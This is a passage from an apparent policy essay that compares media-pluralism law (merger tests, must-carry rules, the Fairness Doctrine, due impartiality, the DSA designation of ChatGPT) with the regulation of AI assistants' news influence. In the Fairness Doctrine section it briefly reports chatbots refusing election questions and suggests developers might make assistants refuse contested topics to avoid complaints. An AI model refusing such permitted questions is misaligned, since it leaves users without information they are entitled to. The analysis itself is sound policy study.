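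The fullest example is 21st Century Fox's attempt to buy the rest of the broadcaster Sky, which it already partly owned. The minister intervened in March 2017. According to Ofcom's *Public interest test report*, the bar for a full investigation was low because the minister needed only a reasonable belief that the deal might be against the public interest. The case went to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in September. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by 21st Century Fox, Inc of Sky Plc* records that the inquiry reviewed around 100,000 submissions and lists an appendix on studies of which outlets lead the agenda.

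The CMA considered the influence of the companies' common shareholder, the Murdoch Family Trust, which owned 39% of both Fox and News Corp, the publisher of *The Sun* and *The Times*. The trust's outlets reached nearly a third of the UK population. According to Monckton Chambers' *Secretary of State announces decision and publishes CMA final report* (2018), the CMA concluded that full control of Sky would give the trust "too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda". This is a rare case of a regulator treating power over the agenda as a harm in itself.

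On 5 June 2018 the minister accepted the CMA's finding and its remedy of selling Sky News to a suitable buyer, according to the CMA's *21st Century Fox / Sky merger inquiry* (2017). The sale became unnecessary when the American cable company Comcast outbid Fox for Sky that September. The case is therefore good evidence of how a regulator can reason about influence, but it doesn't show whether the remedy would have worked.

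In 2025 Parliament approved an order that widened the test by replacing "newspapers" with "news media", which includes online publications, according to CMS's *Government confirms reform to media ownership and merger control rules*. In February 2026 the minister triggered the test again over a bid for the *Telegraph* by the *Daily Mail*'s owner, according to Ofcom's *Public interest test on the potential merger situation* (2026).

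The minister could probably intervene if OpenAI bought a newspaper, but there would be no merger to review if ChatGPT came to supply a third of the country's news simply by being popular. A version suited to assistants would let the regulator open an inquiry when a company's share of news passed a set level, however it got there.

### Europe's merger test and Germany's threshold

Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act has the same gap. It requires each EU country to assess media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence, separately from competition law. The assessment covers the effect on public opinion, safeguards for editors, and whether the companies could survive without merging. Carlini and Parcu, in *How article 22 aims to tackle market power*, point out that it includes online platforms only partially. EU law defines a platform as a service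 that stores users' information and spreads it to the public at the users' request. That definition fits Facebook better than a private answer from ChatGPT. A merger of two assistant developers might therefore escape the assessment, though either one's purchase of a newspaper would not.

The test is also too new to have a track record. It takes effect only through national rules, and *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (2026), by CMPF, a research centre at the European University Institute, shows that these are uneven. Finland has assigned the test to its communications agency. France had no draft law, and in March 2026 its highest administrative court ruled that the court could not compel the state to act.

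Germany's rule is different because growth alone can trigger it. Under the federal states' media treaty, the law presumes that a broadcaster has dominant opinion power if its channels average 30% of the television audience over a year, or 25% if it is also strong in a related media market. A company over either threshold can't acquire more channels. It must also sell holdings, reduce its position in the related market, or open itself to outside voices.

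The German commission that applies the rule once tried to add other media to the television figure. When the publisher Axel Springer wanted to buy the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, the commission converted the readership of *Bild* and Springer's other holdings into an equivalent television audience. This raised the broadcaster's share from about 22% to more than 42%, and in 2006 the commission blocked the deal. Eight years later the Federal Administrative Court held that the decision was unlawful, since the television share alone was too far below the thresholds. Anyone who wants to add an assistant's influence to a television audience would also have to choose a conversion rate, and would need a law authorising the conversion.

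A smaller German duty may transfer better to assistants. A general or news channel with 10% of the audience must give independent producers at least 260 minutes a week, including 75 in the evening, and the broadcaster does not control the content. The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be to let an outside newsroom choose part of its unrequested briefings, such as one item out of ten. Users would see at least one story that the developer's system had not selected, and the answers to their own questions would not change.

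### What counts as an assistant's share

Every threshold needs a number, and developers own no newsroom whose audience a regulator could count. The candidates give very different impressions.

| What the regulator counts | What is known for the US | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the assistant | ChatGPT has 44% of adults | Includes people who only draft emails |
| Share of all news use, weighted by frequency | About 5% for all chatbots together | Misses AI summaries and political questions that people don't think of as news |
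| Share of questions about public affairs put to assistants | Unknown | Needs the developers' records, and ignores television and newspapers |
| Share of citations | Available from audits | Measures the newsrooms' influence and not the developer's |

The second figure resembles Ofcom's share of references and is the best starting point, because it compares assistants with everything else people use. On that measure, no developer is close to a German-style threshold. If chatbots have 5% of news use and other sources 95%, and use of the other sources stays the same, chatbot use would have to grow about eightfold before all chatbots together reached 30%. AI summaries in search would bring developers closer to the threshold, particularly Google.

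An assistant with 5% of national news use might still supply nearly all the news a small group gets, and a total like this would not show it. The British test refers to "every different audience", so a regulator should also report how many people get most of their news from a single assistant.

### Cable television and the bottleneck

Ownership rules try to spread control of information channels among different owners. Duties to carry let an owner keep its channel but stop it from shutting certain people out.

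The leading American example is a 1992 law that required cable systems with more than 12 channels to set aside up to a third of them for local broadcast stations. Congress feared that cable companies would drop these stations, with which they competed for advertising. Cable companies said the law forced them to carry other people's speech, and the case, *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, reached the Supreme Court twice.

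In 1994 the Court accepted that cable companies were speakers and that the Constitution protects their choice of channels. But it found that the rule favoured stations because they broadcast over the air, regardless of what they said, so the government only had to show that the rule served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Court said cable differed from newspapers because a newspaper with a local monopoly can't stop its readers from obtaining another publication, whereas a cable company owned the one wire into the home, a bottleneck that let it "silence the voice of competing speakers with a mere flick of the switch".

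The justices sent the case back for evidence, and in 1997 upheld the rule by five votes to four. About 40% of households still relied on broadcast television alone, and stations that lost their cable viewers might have lost too much advertising to keep serving those households. The burden on cable had also turned out to be small, as about 94.5% of systems had not had to drop any channel.

Assistants differ from cable on each of these points. A cable subscriber could not easily get a second wire, but someone who doubts ChatGPT can open a news site in seconds, and nearly all ChatGPT users still use Google. That could change if an assistant became the only practical way to use a device, such as a speaker or glasses without a browser. Space is also scarcer in an assistant's answer. Many cable systems had unused channels, but adding a source to a 200-word answer means cutting something else. An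 assistant also rewrites what it carries, so a newspaper with a legal right to inclusion could still have its main point left out.

American stations can also give up guaranteed carriage and negotiate a fee instead, which popular ones usually do. If assistants had a similar rule, the BBC would probably negotiate, and the guarantee would mostly help small outlets with little bargaining power.

### Radio on request

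Britain has long reserved the top places in television programme guides for its public service broadcasters, which have legal duties to provide news and other programmes. The justification is that people can't benefit from a service they don't find. The Media Act 2024 extends this priority to the menus of internet-connected televisions. Platforms that the minister designates will have to make players such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX available, prominent and easy to reach. Advanced Television's *Ofcom updates on Media Act implementation* reports that Ofcom provisionally favoured designating 14 platforms. The new rule's effect on viewing is not yet known.

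The same Act already applies to assistants through its rules on radio. About 18% of British radio listening now happens through voice-activated devices, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the designation of Radio Selection Services* (2026). When a user asks for a station, a designated service must play it, using the stream the station prefers and without charging the station. It can't insert advertisements without the station's agreement, and the only other thing it may add is a brief identification. The government's reason, quoted in Ofcom's *Designation of radio selection services*, was the risk of a "shift in the balance of power between platforms and stations".

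In March 2026, Ofcom recommended designating Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri, using a threshold of 700,000 people who listen to radio through the service, or about 1% of the population. Germany's 30% threshold is far higher, but forcing a company to sell holdings requires much stronger evidence of power than requiring it to play a station on request. Playing a station is a small burden, so it makes sense to impose that duty early.

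The products covered by Ofcom's consultation, *Designation of Radio Selection Services* (2025), were already changing when it began. Radiocentre (2025), the trade body for commercial radio, complained that Ofcom's research had missed two new AI assistants, Gemini and Alexa+, and warned that listening spread over many small services might escape the rules. In July 2026 the government responded that it would treat Alexa+ as the same service as Alexa, because the user's contract and most of the functions carry over. It expected to treat Google's move to Gemini and an AI version of Siri in the same way. If the final regulations keep this approach, assistants built on large language models will have a legal duty to carry other people's journalism, but only as live radio and when a user asks for it.

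### A guarantee for public service news

When a user asks an open question such as "What's happening in Britain today?", a broader rule might require the assistant to include a labelled link to a current report from a public service broadcaster.

Someone would have to decide which outlets qualify. Britain already has lists for broadcasting, because the law names its public service broadcasters and Ofcom licenses radio stations. It has no such list for newspapers or websites, and a minister who wrote one would be choosing which journalism the public sees. Where a government controls its public broadcaster, the rule would make assistants distribute the government's own account. General criteria, such as a published corrections policy and independence from government, would be safer than a list of names, but an independent body would still have to apply them. The guarantee could also entrench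 large outlets, which assistants already tend to favour.

The objection about forced speech is strongest in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws on how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court's majority said that a platform makes protected choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that the government can't alter those choices just to produce a better balance of views. Defenders of a guarantee could point out that Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the choices to an AI tool. A guarantee would also be easier to defend if it required a separate box of links rather than a sentence in the assistant's own voice. Readers would see the box as someone else's material, much as cable viewers knew that the local news was not the cable company's. European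 law gives governments more room to promote pluralism, provided they act proportionately.

The third objection is that people may not want the BBC. The assistant would override the choice of a user who distrusts the BBC or has asked for foreign coverage. The radio rule is easy to defend because it only requires the assistant to do what the user has asked. A news rule could work the same way. If someone asked what the BBC is reporting, the assistant would have to fetch the BBC's current stories, name and link to them, and keep the BBC's order. Developers could probably meet much of this duty already, since the assistants that Bridgman and Owen tested usually credited an outlet when asked to. The BBC would have to let the assistant read its pages, which it has often refused to do.

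A duty that depends on a request protects people who already know what they want, but not those who never think to ask, who are the easiest to influence. A guaranteed link would reach them, but many would never open it. To affect the agenda, the broadcaster's choice of stories would have to appear in the answer itself, where the objection about forced speech is strongest. On balance, the duty to honour requests is worth having now, but the broader guarantee would need evidence that one assistant had become a bottleneck for a large part of the public.

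### Building an alternative or offering a choice

Governments can also add a voice instead of regulating the existing ones, as they did by founding public broadcasters. The BBC released a trial version of its own voice assistant, Beeb, in 2020, but it never reached a mass audience. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that others can build on and whose training data and methods anyone can examine. Apertus is not a news service, but a broadcaster could combine a model like it with its own reporting and publish the rules by which it selects stories.

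Such an assistant would give people an alternative without forcing any company to say anything. But a broadcaster that saved money by using a commercial model would inherit that model's biases, including the tilt that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found in all eight models they tested. Public money also gives politicians leverage, so the assistant would need the protections that good public broadcasters have, such as long-term funding and an independent board. Above all, people would have to use it, and they tend to stay with the assistant that comes with their phone.

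A choice screen, which asks people to pick a product when they set up a device, is supposed to solve that problem. European regulators have made Google show Android users a choice of search engines, yet Google still handles the great majority of European searches. An American experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues suggests why. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, but when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them wanted to keep it. People may need to try an unfamiliar assistant before they can make a meaningful choice, so a trial period would probably do more than a list of names. The screen would also have to offer independent systems, because choosing between two assistants that run on the same model changes little.

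Users could choose which outlets their assistant draws on, as well as which assistant they use. Google already lets people select preferred sources, which then appear more often in the Top Stories section of its search results. If every assistant offered this, the government would not have to decide which outlets qualify, and developers would not have to carry sources their users didn't want. But most people would probably never change the setting, so the developer's default would still determine which news they get.

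## Rules of fairness, reply and editorial separation

Limits on ownership and duties to carry other voices mostly don't restrict an editor's own choices. Laws about fairness and reply, and rules that journalists adopted for themselves, applied to those choices directly.

### The duty to cover and the duty to be fair

In 1949 the FCC set out two duties for every American radio and television station, which together became known as the Fairness Doctrine. A station had to spend a reasonable amount of airtime on controversial issues of public importance, and it had to give opposing views on them a fair hearing. The first duty concerned agenda-setting and the second concerned framing. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* explains that a station had to work out which views were missing, find suitable people to present them, and pay for the airtime if no sponsor would, rather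 than just give time to people who asked for it.

A separate equal-time rule covers only candidates for office. A station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer the same opportunity to the others, but appearances in genuine news programmes don't count.

The doctrine reached the Supreme Court through a dispute over a 15-minute broadcast. In November 1964 the Pennsylvania station WGCB carried a programme in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a book criticising the politician Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that Cook had been fired for making false charges and had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time.

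In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's fairness and reply rules because frequencies were scarce. If 100 people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away. The Court reasoned that the ten who get licences have no better constitutional claim than the rest, so the government can require them to present views that would otherwise be kept off the air. It put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. Broadcasters warned that they would avoid controversy to escape the rules. The Court called this speculative, but said it could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage.

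By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. It rarely punished a station for ignoring an issue, partly because few people complained about missing coverage. But a station that covered a dispute risked a complaint, legal costs and, in the worst case, its licence, so the safest course was to say nothing. One radio station in Southern California dropped a series on religious cults after spending money to prepare it.

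Much of this evidence came from broadcasters, who had an interest in repeal. Evidence from opponents of repeal is no better. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported a study by Essential Information, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, which found that commercial stations gave 51% less time to issue-oriented public affairs in 1988 than in 1979. Much of that fall may have come before the doctrine ended in 1987, and the FCC had already dropped other programming guidelines for television in 1984. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that the doctrine had been preventing stations from airing many more serious programmes.

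Both houses of Congress voted in the spring of 1987 to write the fairness doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Fairness Doctrine*. On 4 August the FCC's commissioners voted unanimously to abolish the doctrine (Poynter, 2025). They argued that the growth of broadcasting and cable had ended the scarcity on which *Red Lion* rested. An appeals court upheld the repeal without deciding whether the doctrine was unconstitutional.

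Like the ownership ban, the Fairness Doctrine was justified by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which doesn't apply to assistants. The FCC's enforcement problem would be worse with assistants. Anyone in Syracuse could notice that the local station had ignored a strike, but an assistant's user sees only her own answers. A regulator that relied on complaints would mostly hear about assistants that discussed contested issues, so developers could protect themselves by having their assistants refuse to discuss them. Damião and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Copilot were already refusing some election questions in 2024, when no fairness rule applied to them.

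### A candidate who wanted to answer a newspaper

In 1972, the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a Miami teachers' union leader who was running for the Florida House of Representatives. One accused him of "shakedown statesmanship". The paper refused to print his replies, so he sued under a 1913 Florida law that entitled any candidate attacked by a newspaper to a free reply, as prominent as the attack and no longer than it.

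In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court reasoned that a forced reply costs money and takes up space the paper might have used for something else, and that editors might avoid criticising candidates so they wouldn't have to print replies. Even if a reply cost nothing, the law would still interfere with editors' decisions about what to publish. Justice White agreed, although five years earlier he had written the *Red Lion* opinion, which upheld reply rules for broadcasters. The cases differed because anyone could in principle start a newspaper, while broadcast frequencies were limited.

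Tornillo's supporters argued that chains, wire services and one-newspaper towns had put the power to shape opinion in a few hands, and that starting a rival paper had become almost impossible. The justices spent several pages on this argument and found some merit in it, but not enough to justify the right-of-reply law. People who want fairness rules for assistants because only a few companies can afford to build good ones make much the same argument.

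Some of the Court's reasons are weaker for an assistant. A paragraph of reply costs a developer almost nothing, and an answer has no fixed number of columns, although users will read only so much. The developer could also deliver the reply to the people who saw the attack, which a newspaper can't do. But Tornillo knew about the editorials because the *Herald* published them. A candidate can't know what an assistant told 10,000 voters in private, and each may have read something different. The objection to government interference in editorial choices still applies if an assistant's answers involve such choices, which is now a disputed question in American courts.

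### Due impartiality in Britain

British law also treats newspapers and broadcasters differently, but it has kept its fairness rules. Newspapers may be partisan, while the Communications Act 2003 requires licensed television and radio services to report news with due impartiality. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a broadcaster need not give every view equal time or balance an astronomer with someone who believes the Earth is flat. On major political controversies, Ofcom expects a wide range of significant views, each given due weight, in the same programme or in clearly linked ones. During elections, broadcasters must consider each party's past and current support.

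Ofcom can direct a broadcaster to air its findings, impose a fine, or revoke a licence. In 2019 it fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 over seven programmes, on subjects including the Salisbury poisonings and the war in Syria, and RT lost its appeals. Unlike the FCC, Ofcom has not had to show that frequencies are scarce, because British courts do not apply the First Amendment and the case for the impartiality rule rests more on broadcasting's influence.

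In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, Britain's ban on political advertising in broadcasting. The majority thought that broadcasting had an immediate and powerful effect, and that online information had less impact because people choose what to look at and don't all see it at once. An assistant's answers are private and arrive at different times, so on this reasoning they need less regulation. But the judges were thinking of an internet in which people choose among many sources. An assistant makes most of that choice for them, and if it gives similar answers to everyone who asks a question, the combined effect could resemble that of a broadcast.

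An impartiality rule for assistants would have to leave room for what the user wants. If someone asks for a speech against a rent cap, a balanced speech would be useless. The rule could sensibly apply to answers to neutral questions and to unrequested briefings. Ofcom judges a recording that everyone can watch, but to judge an assistant it would need a large sample of answers, since one unbalanced answer might be due to chance.

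### When choosing what to include counts as speech

Any such rule in the United States would face the same First Amendment objection as a guarantee for public service news. The Texas law in *Moody v. NetChoice* barred large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) rejected Texas's aim of a better balance of views, and compared Facebook's main feed to an opinion page and to a parade whose organisers could exclude a group they disagreed with. The First Amendment protects those who compile other people's speech even if they include almost all of it, and the speaker's unusual power made no difference.

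The justices returned the Texas case and a similar one from Florida to the lower courts because nobody had examined everything the laws covered. The majority did not consider feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do, not to the company's own content standards. It said that the government can enforce competition law and can make companies explain their decisions if doing so does not unduly burden their speech.

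Lawyers read the decision in opposite ways. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sees it as recognising platforms' right to choose what their users see. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases* stresses how few activities the justices labelled protected, and points out that the majority depended on justices who also wrote separately. One of them, Justice Barrett, raised a doubt about AI tools that concerns cases where a model itself determines, for instance, which posts are "hateful". Her doubt does not extend to a company whose staff decide what to exclude and use an algorithm to carry that out.

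An assistant has features of both. A developer that writes detailed rules on political questions resembles Facebook with its published standards, and those rules are evidence that the answers express the company's choices. A prompt that only asks for "balanced" answers is closer to Barrett's doubtful case. It is even more doubtful that Grok's searches for Musk's opinions expressed xAI's choices, because xAI says nobody decided that Grok should make them.

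### Courts and chatbots

The first prominent ruling on chatbots came in a case unrelated to politics, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a teenage boy who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot sued its maker, which argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, refused to dismiss the case, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared chatbots to media that courts already protect, but Courthouse News quotes her objection that the question was how they are similar, not whether they are.

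The two sides disagreed about whether speech requires a speaker who intends to convey something. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the mother argued that language models don't have intentions as humans do, so the company had to show intention behind the words. The company replied that its chatbots produced pure speech, and that a court need not look for an intended message in pure speech.

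Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports that Conway did let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. This right might protect assistants even if nobody counts as the speaker. In *Red Lion*, the audience's rights justified regulating broadcasters, while here a company used them as a defence against a lawsuit. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds this odd because the company was neither the listener nor clearly claiming to be the publisher.

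The ruling is a weak precedent because one trial judge made it at an early stage and the parties later settled. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that what an AI produces is speech, and warns that otherwise the government would decide which answers are allowed. On the other side, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who argued that language models string words together without reference to meaning.

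As of July 2026, according to the same article, courts had given no definitive guidance. A case against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University was still at an early stage. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In August a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises the judge for protecting companies' decisions to block speech but not their decisions to recommend it. If other courts drew the same line for assistants, developers would have more freedom to omit an outlet than to recommend one, and omissions are harder for users to notice.

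Speech protection can also expose a company to liability. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. TikTok therefore lost the immunity that American law gives platforms for other people's posts and had to face a lawsuit over a child's death. Developers who call an assistant's answers their own expression make it harder for themselves to disclaim responsibility for those answers.

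Regulators have the least room to require balance. If answers are speech, a law that made assistants present both sides of every controversy would share the Texas law's purpose, which the *Moody* majority rejected even under a lenient test. If answers aren't speech, the law might survive, but opponents could still invoke users' right to receive the answers. Competition law, bans on deceptive advertising and requirements to disclose plain facts are easier to defend in court under either reading because they don't depend on a view about what an answer should say.

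### Advertisements next to the answer

Newspapers usually separate advertising from news in two ways. They label advertisements so that readers can recognise them, and they keep advertisers from influencing the reporting. The *Los Angeles Times* failed at the second in 1999, when it agreed to share the profits from an issue of its magazine about a new sports arena with the arena. Its journalists protested when they found out. Labelling could not have fixed the problem, because the articles were real journalism and the conflict of interest came from the profit-sharing deal.

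OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and the test began in February with adults in the United States on the free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers, prevent them from influencing the answers, and not sell users' conversations to advertisers. It also said it would not show advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Google put advertisements in AI Overviews in 2024 and began testing them in AI Mode in 2025. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions.

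Users can see whether an advertisement is labelled, but not whether the advertiser affected the answer above it. OpenAI's promise that advertisers don't affect answers is still useful because it is a factual claim. If it were false, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, could act without judging whether any answer was fair.

Keeping advertisements away from politics protects political answers from sponsors, but those answers then earn no advertising revenue directly. A developer that depended on advertising would therefore gain if its suggested follow-up questions led people from an election to holidays. There is no evidence that any developer does this, but newspaper editors would recognise the incentive, since newspapers have long added travel and motoring sections to attract advertisers. A promise that advertisers will not affect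 answers does not address this incentive, because it does not cover which subjects come up.

### Corrections, press councils and readers' editors

Many people who read a mistake in a newspaper will miss the printed correction. The developer of an AI assistant could do better, because it usually has a record of who received which answer and could notify them. It would first have to find the other versions of the mistake, since thousands of users may have received it in different words. Correction is also the duty that American law leaves the most room to impose. Justice Brennan wrote in the *Tornillo* case that the decision did not affect laws requiring a newspaper to retract a defamatory statement that someone has proved false.

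In Europe, people can already demand that companies correct inaccurate personal data about them. In 2025 the privacy group noyb used this right to complain on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. The right belongs to individuals, so a candidate could use it but a political party could not. It is also of little use against an answer that mentions neither the candidate nor the party.

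Press councils hear complaints from outsiders. The largest in Britain is the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which most national newspapers have joined by contract, though not *The Guardian* or the *Financial Times*. Under its code, newspapers must avoid inaccurate or misleading information and correct significant errors prominently, but they are free to campaign and take sides. IPSO can order a correction, decide how prominent it should be, and fine members up to £1 million for serious and systemic failures. The American equivalent, the National News Council, ran from 1973 to 1984. It was voluntary and had no power to punish, and some of the biggest outlets, including *The New York Times*, refused to cooperate.

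A council for assistants would need only a few members to cover most users, but losing one, such as OpenAI, would defeat much of its purpose. It would also have trouble establishing the facts of a complaint. A complainant to IPSO can point to a printed article, but a screenshot of an answer doesn't show what the user had said earlier, what the assistant remembered about her, or how often other people get the same result.

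A readers' editor at an AI developer could find out what causes a tilt in an assistant's answers. *The Guardian* appointed a readers' editor in 1997 to investigate complaints and publish the conclusions, and only the trust that owns the paper can dismiss the editor. *The New York Times* had a similar public editor from 2003 to 2017. Neither could rewrite the news, but both could ask colleagues why a story had run. Someone in that position at a developer could read the full system prompt, check the search logs and compare answers from before and after a change. Camargo proved that answers alone can't reveal the cause of a tilt, but an insider would have this other evidence too. The weakness, as at a newspaper, is that the company can abolish the post, as *The New York Times* did.

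### The rules developers write for their models

Developers' published rules are the closest thing assistants have to an editorial code. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024 and has revised it several times. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train Claude.

Both companies ask broadly the same of their models on contested issues. OpenAI wants its models to describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and not to pursue their own agenda. Since 2025 it has listed selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways a model could wrongly steer a user. This rules out biased gatekeeping more directly than IPSO's code or the Fairness Doctrine does.

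Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides and keeps quiet about their own opinions. By default, Claude should give several perspectives where there is no consensus, use neutral terms and not volunteer its views on divisive subjects. It should also say plainly what clear evidence shows, even if some people won't like it. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance in an app that gives one-sided arguments for debate practice, so the rules may not describe how Claude behaves in another company's product.

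Both sets of rules deal mainly with how to answer a question about a contested subject. They give much less guidance on which subjects to raise when a user asks what is happening in the world. The Fairness Doctrine did require broadcasters to cover important issues, though the FCC rarely enforced that requirement.

The rules also differ from an editorial code in who has to follow them. A reporter who breaks a code can explain herself, and an editor can discipline her. Developers train a model to follow their rules, but training works imperfectly, so a breach may show only that the training failed. Users can rate or report an answer, and outsiders can criticise the documents, but no independent body decides whether an answer broke the rules. The company writes the rules, interprets them and tests its own models against them. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each tested their own models for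 even-handedness.

### A party that the assistant leaves out

Suppose a small party, the River Party, has 6% in the polls. Its staff ask an assistant 200 times, "Which parties are standing, and what do they want?" Nearly every answer lists five parties. The River Party appears in eight answers (4%), while a rival with 7% in the polls appears in 190 (95%). Short lists can leave out a party almost entirely because it has slightly less support than a rival, even if nobody is hostile to it. Assistants do not always have this effect. Geiß found that chatbots in Norway made smaller parties more visible than the news did.

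The table applies each set of rules to the complaint as if it covered assistants.

| Where the party complains | What it would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, under the Fairness Doctrine | A view on a controversial issue was missing from the overall coverage | Time for that view, unless another party had already put it, because the doctrine protected views and not parties |
| FCC, under the equal-time rule | A rival candidate had used the service | Probably nothing, because a summary of the parties looks like news |
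| Court, under Florida's reply law | An attack on its candidate | Nothing, because silence is not an attack |
| Ofcom, under due impartiality | Too little weight in an election, given its support | A good chance of success, because 6% is hard to square with almost no coverage |
| Press council | An inaccurate or misleading answer | A correction if the answer presented the five as the full list, and probably nothing if it called them "the main parties" |
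| Readers' editor | A reason to investigate | An explanation and perhaps a change, but no penalty |
| Developer, under its own rules | A significant view was left out | Whatever the company decides |

The party could use few of these. Assistants have no broadcasting licence, so Ofcom can't apply its impartiality rules to them, and the Fairness Doctrine and the Florida law are no longer in force. A US law requiring assistants to name the party would face a challenge under *Moody*. The party can still write to the developer or take its 200 answers to a journalist.

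A political group could not count on being able to advertise alongside an AI assistant's political answers, since OpenAI has said that it would keep advertisements away from political subjects. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court gave American broadcasters a similar freedom when it declined to give political groups a right to buy airtime. The justices agreed with the FCC that wealthy people might monopolise the time, and that officials would end up deciding case by case who should be heard.

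The developer could solve the River Party's problem by having its assistant start from the official list of parties on the ballot whenever someone asks who is standing. Nobody would have to judge which views deserve attention, and Ofcom's idea of due weight could still determine how much space each party gets. In a country with 30 registered parties, though, the complete list would take up most of the answer, and few users would read as far as the River Party.

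## Disclosure, fair ranking and outside audit

The River Party's staff had to ask an assistant 200 questions to show that it was leaving their party out. Rules on disclosure and audit shift some of that work onto the developer without dictating what the assistant should say. The broadest such rules to apply to an assistant so far are in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which supervises the largest services under the Act, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine.

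### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The Commission can designate a search engine once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI earlier reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The companies supply these figures themselves. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer count of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. This count covers people who used ChatGPT's search features for any purpose, not only for news.

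The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can answer questions by searching the web. On this reading, a written summary counts as a search result, as a list of links does.

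The label fits awkwardly because the Act regulates intermediaries, which pass on other people's material. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University points out that an intermediary is supposed to be neutral toward the content, whereas a chatbot writes most of its own and may come close to editing. The more an assistant acts like an editor, the more its influence over the agenda matters and the worse the label fits. The Commission's other option, "platform", would have been worse. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this label would have treated the model's answers as content uploaded by somebody else, for which platforms are protected from liability.

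It is still unclear which answers the designation covers. OpenAI counted only search users, but the Commission designated "ChatGPT" as a whole. Stan cites a Politico report that the Act should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for wider coverage, because companies must assess risks from their service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function.

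Whether the duties cover answers written without a search matters a great deal for agenda-setting. Southern reported that most of ChatGPT's answers to logged-out free users involved no search. If the duties applied only to searches, OpenAI would not have to examine an answer in which the model listed an election's main issues from memory, and it could reduce its legal duties by making ChatGPT search less often. The wider reading makes more sense, since the same model writes both kinds of answer and OpenAI's settings influence when it searches.

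OpenAI's response was mild. A spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Its main reservation is a note beside its user figures that nobody should rely on them except to comply with the Act. Lawyers have objected more strongly. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* quotes one of them, Barata, who argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense, and that elaborate answers should be treated differently even when they draw on a search. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations and lost in the EU's General Court in 2025, but neither company's service writes its own answers.

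The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", so the duties do not yet apply in early December 2026. Press reports gave other dates for when the duties begin. The Irish Times gave the end of December, and another report gave the end of November.

### What OpenAI will have to assess and show

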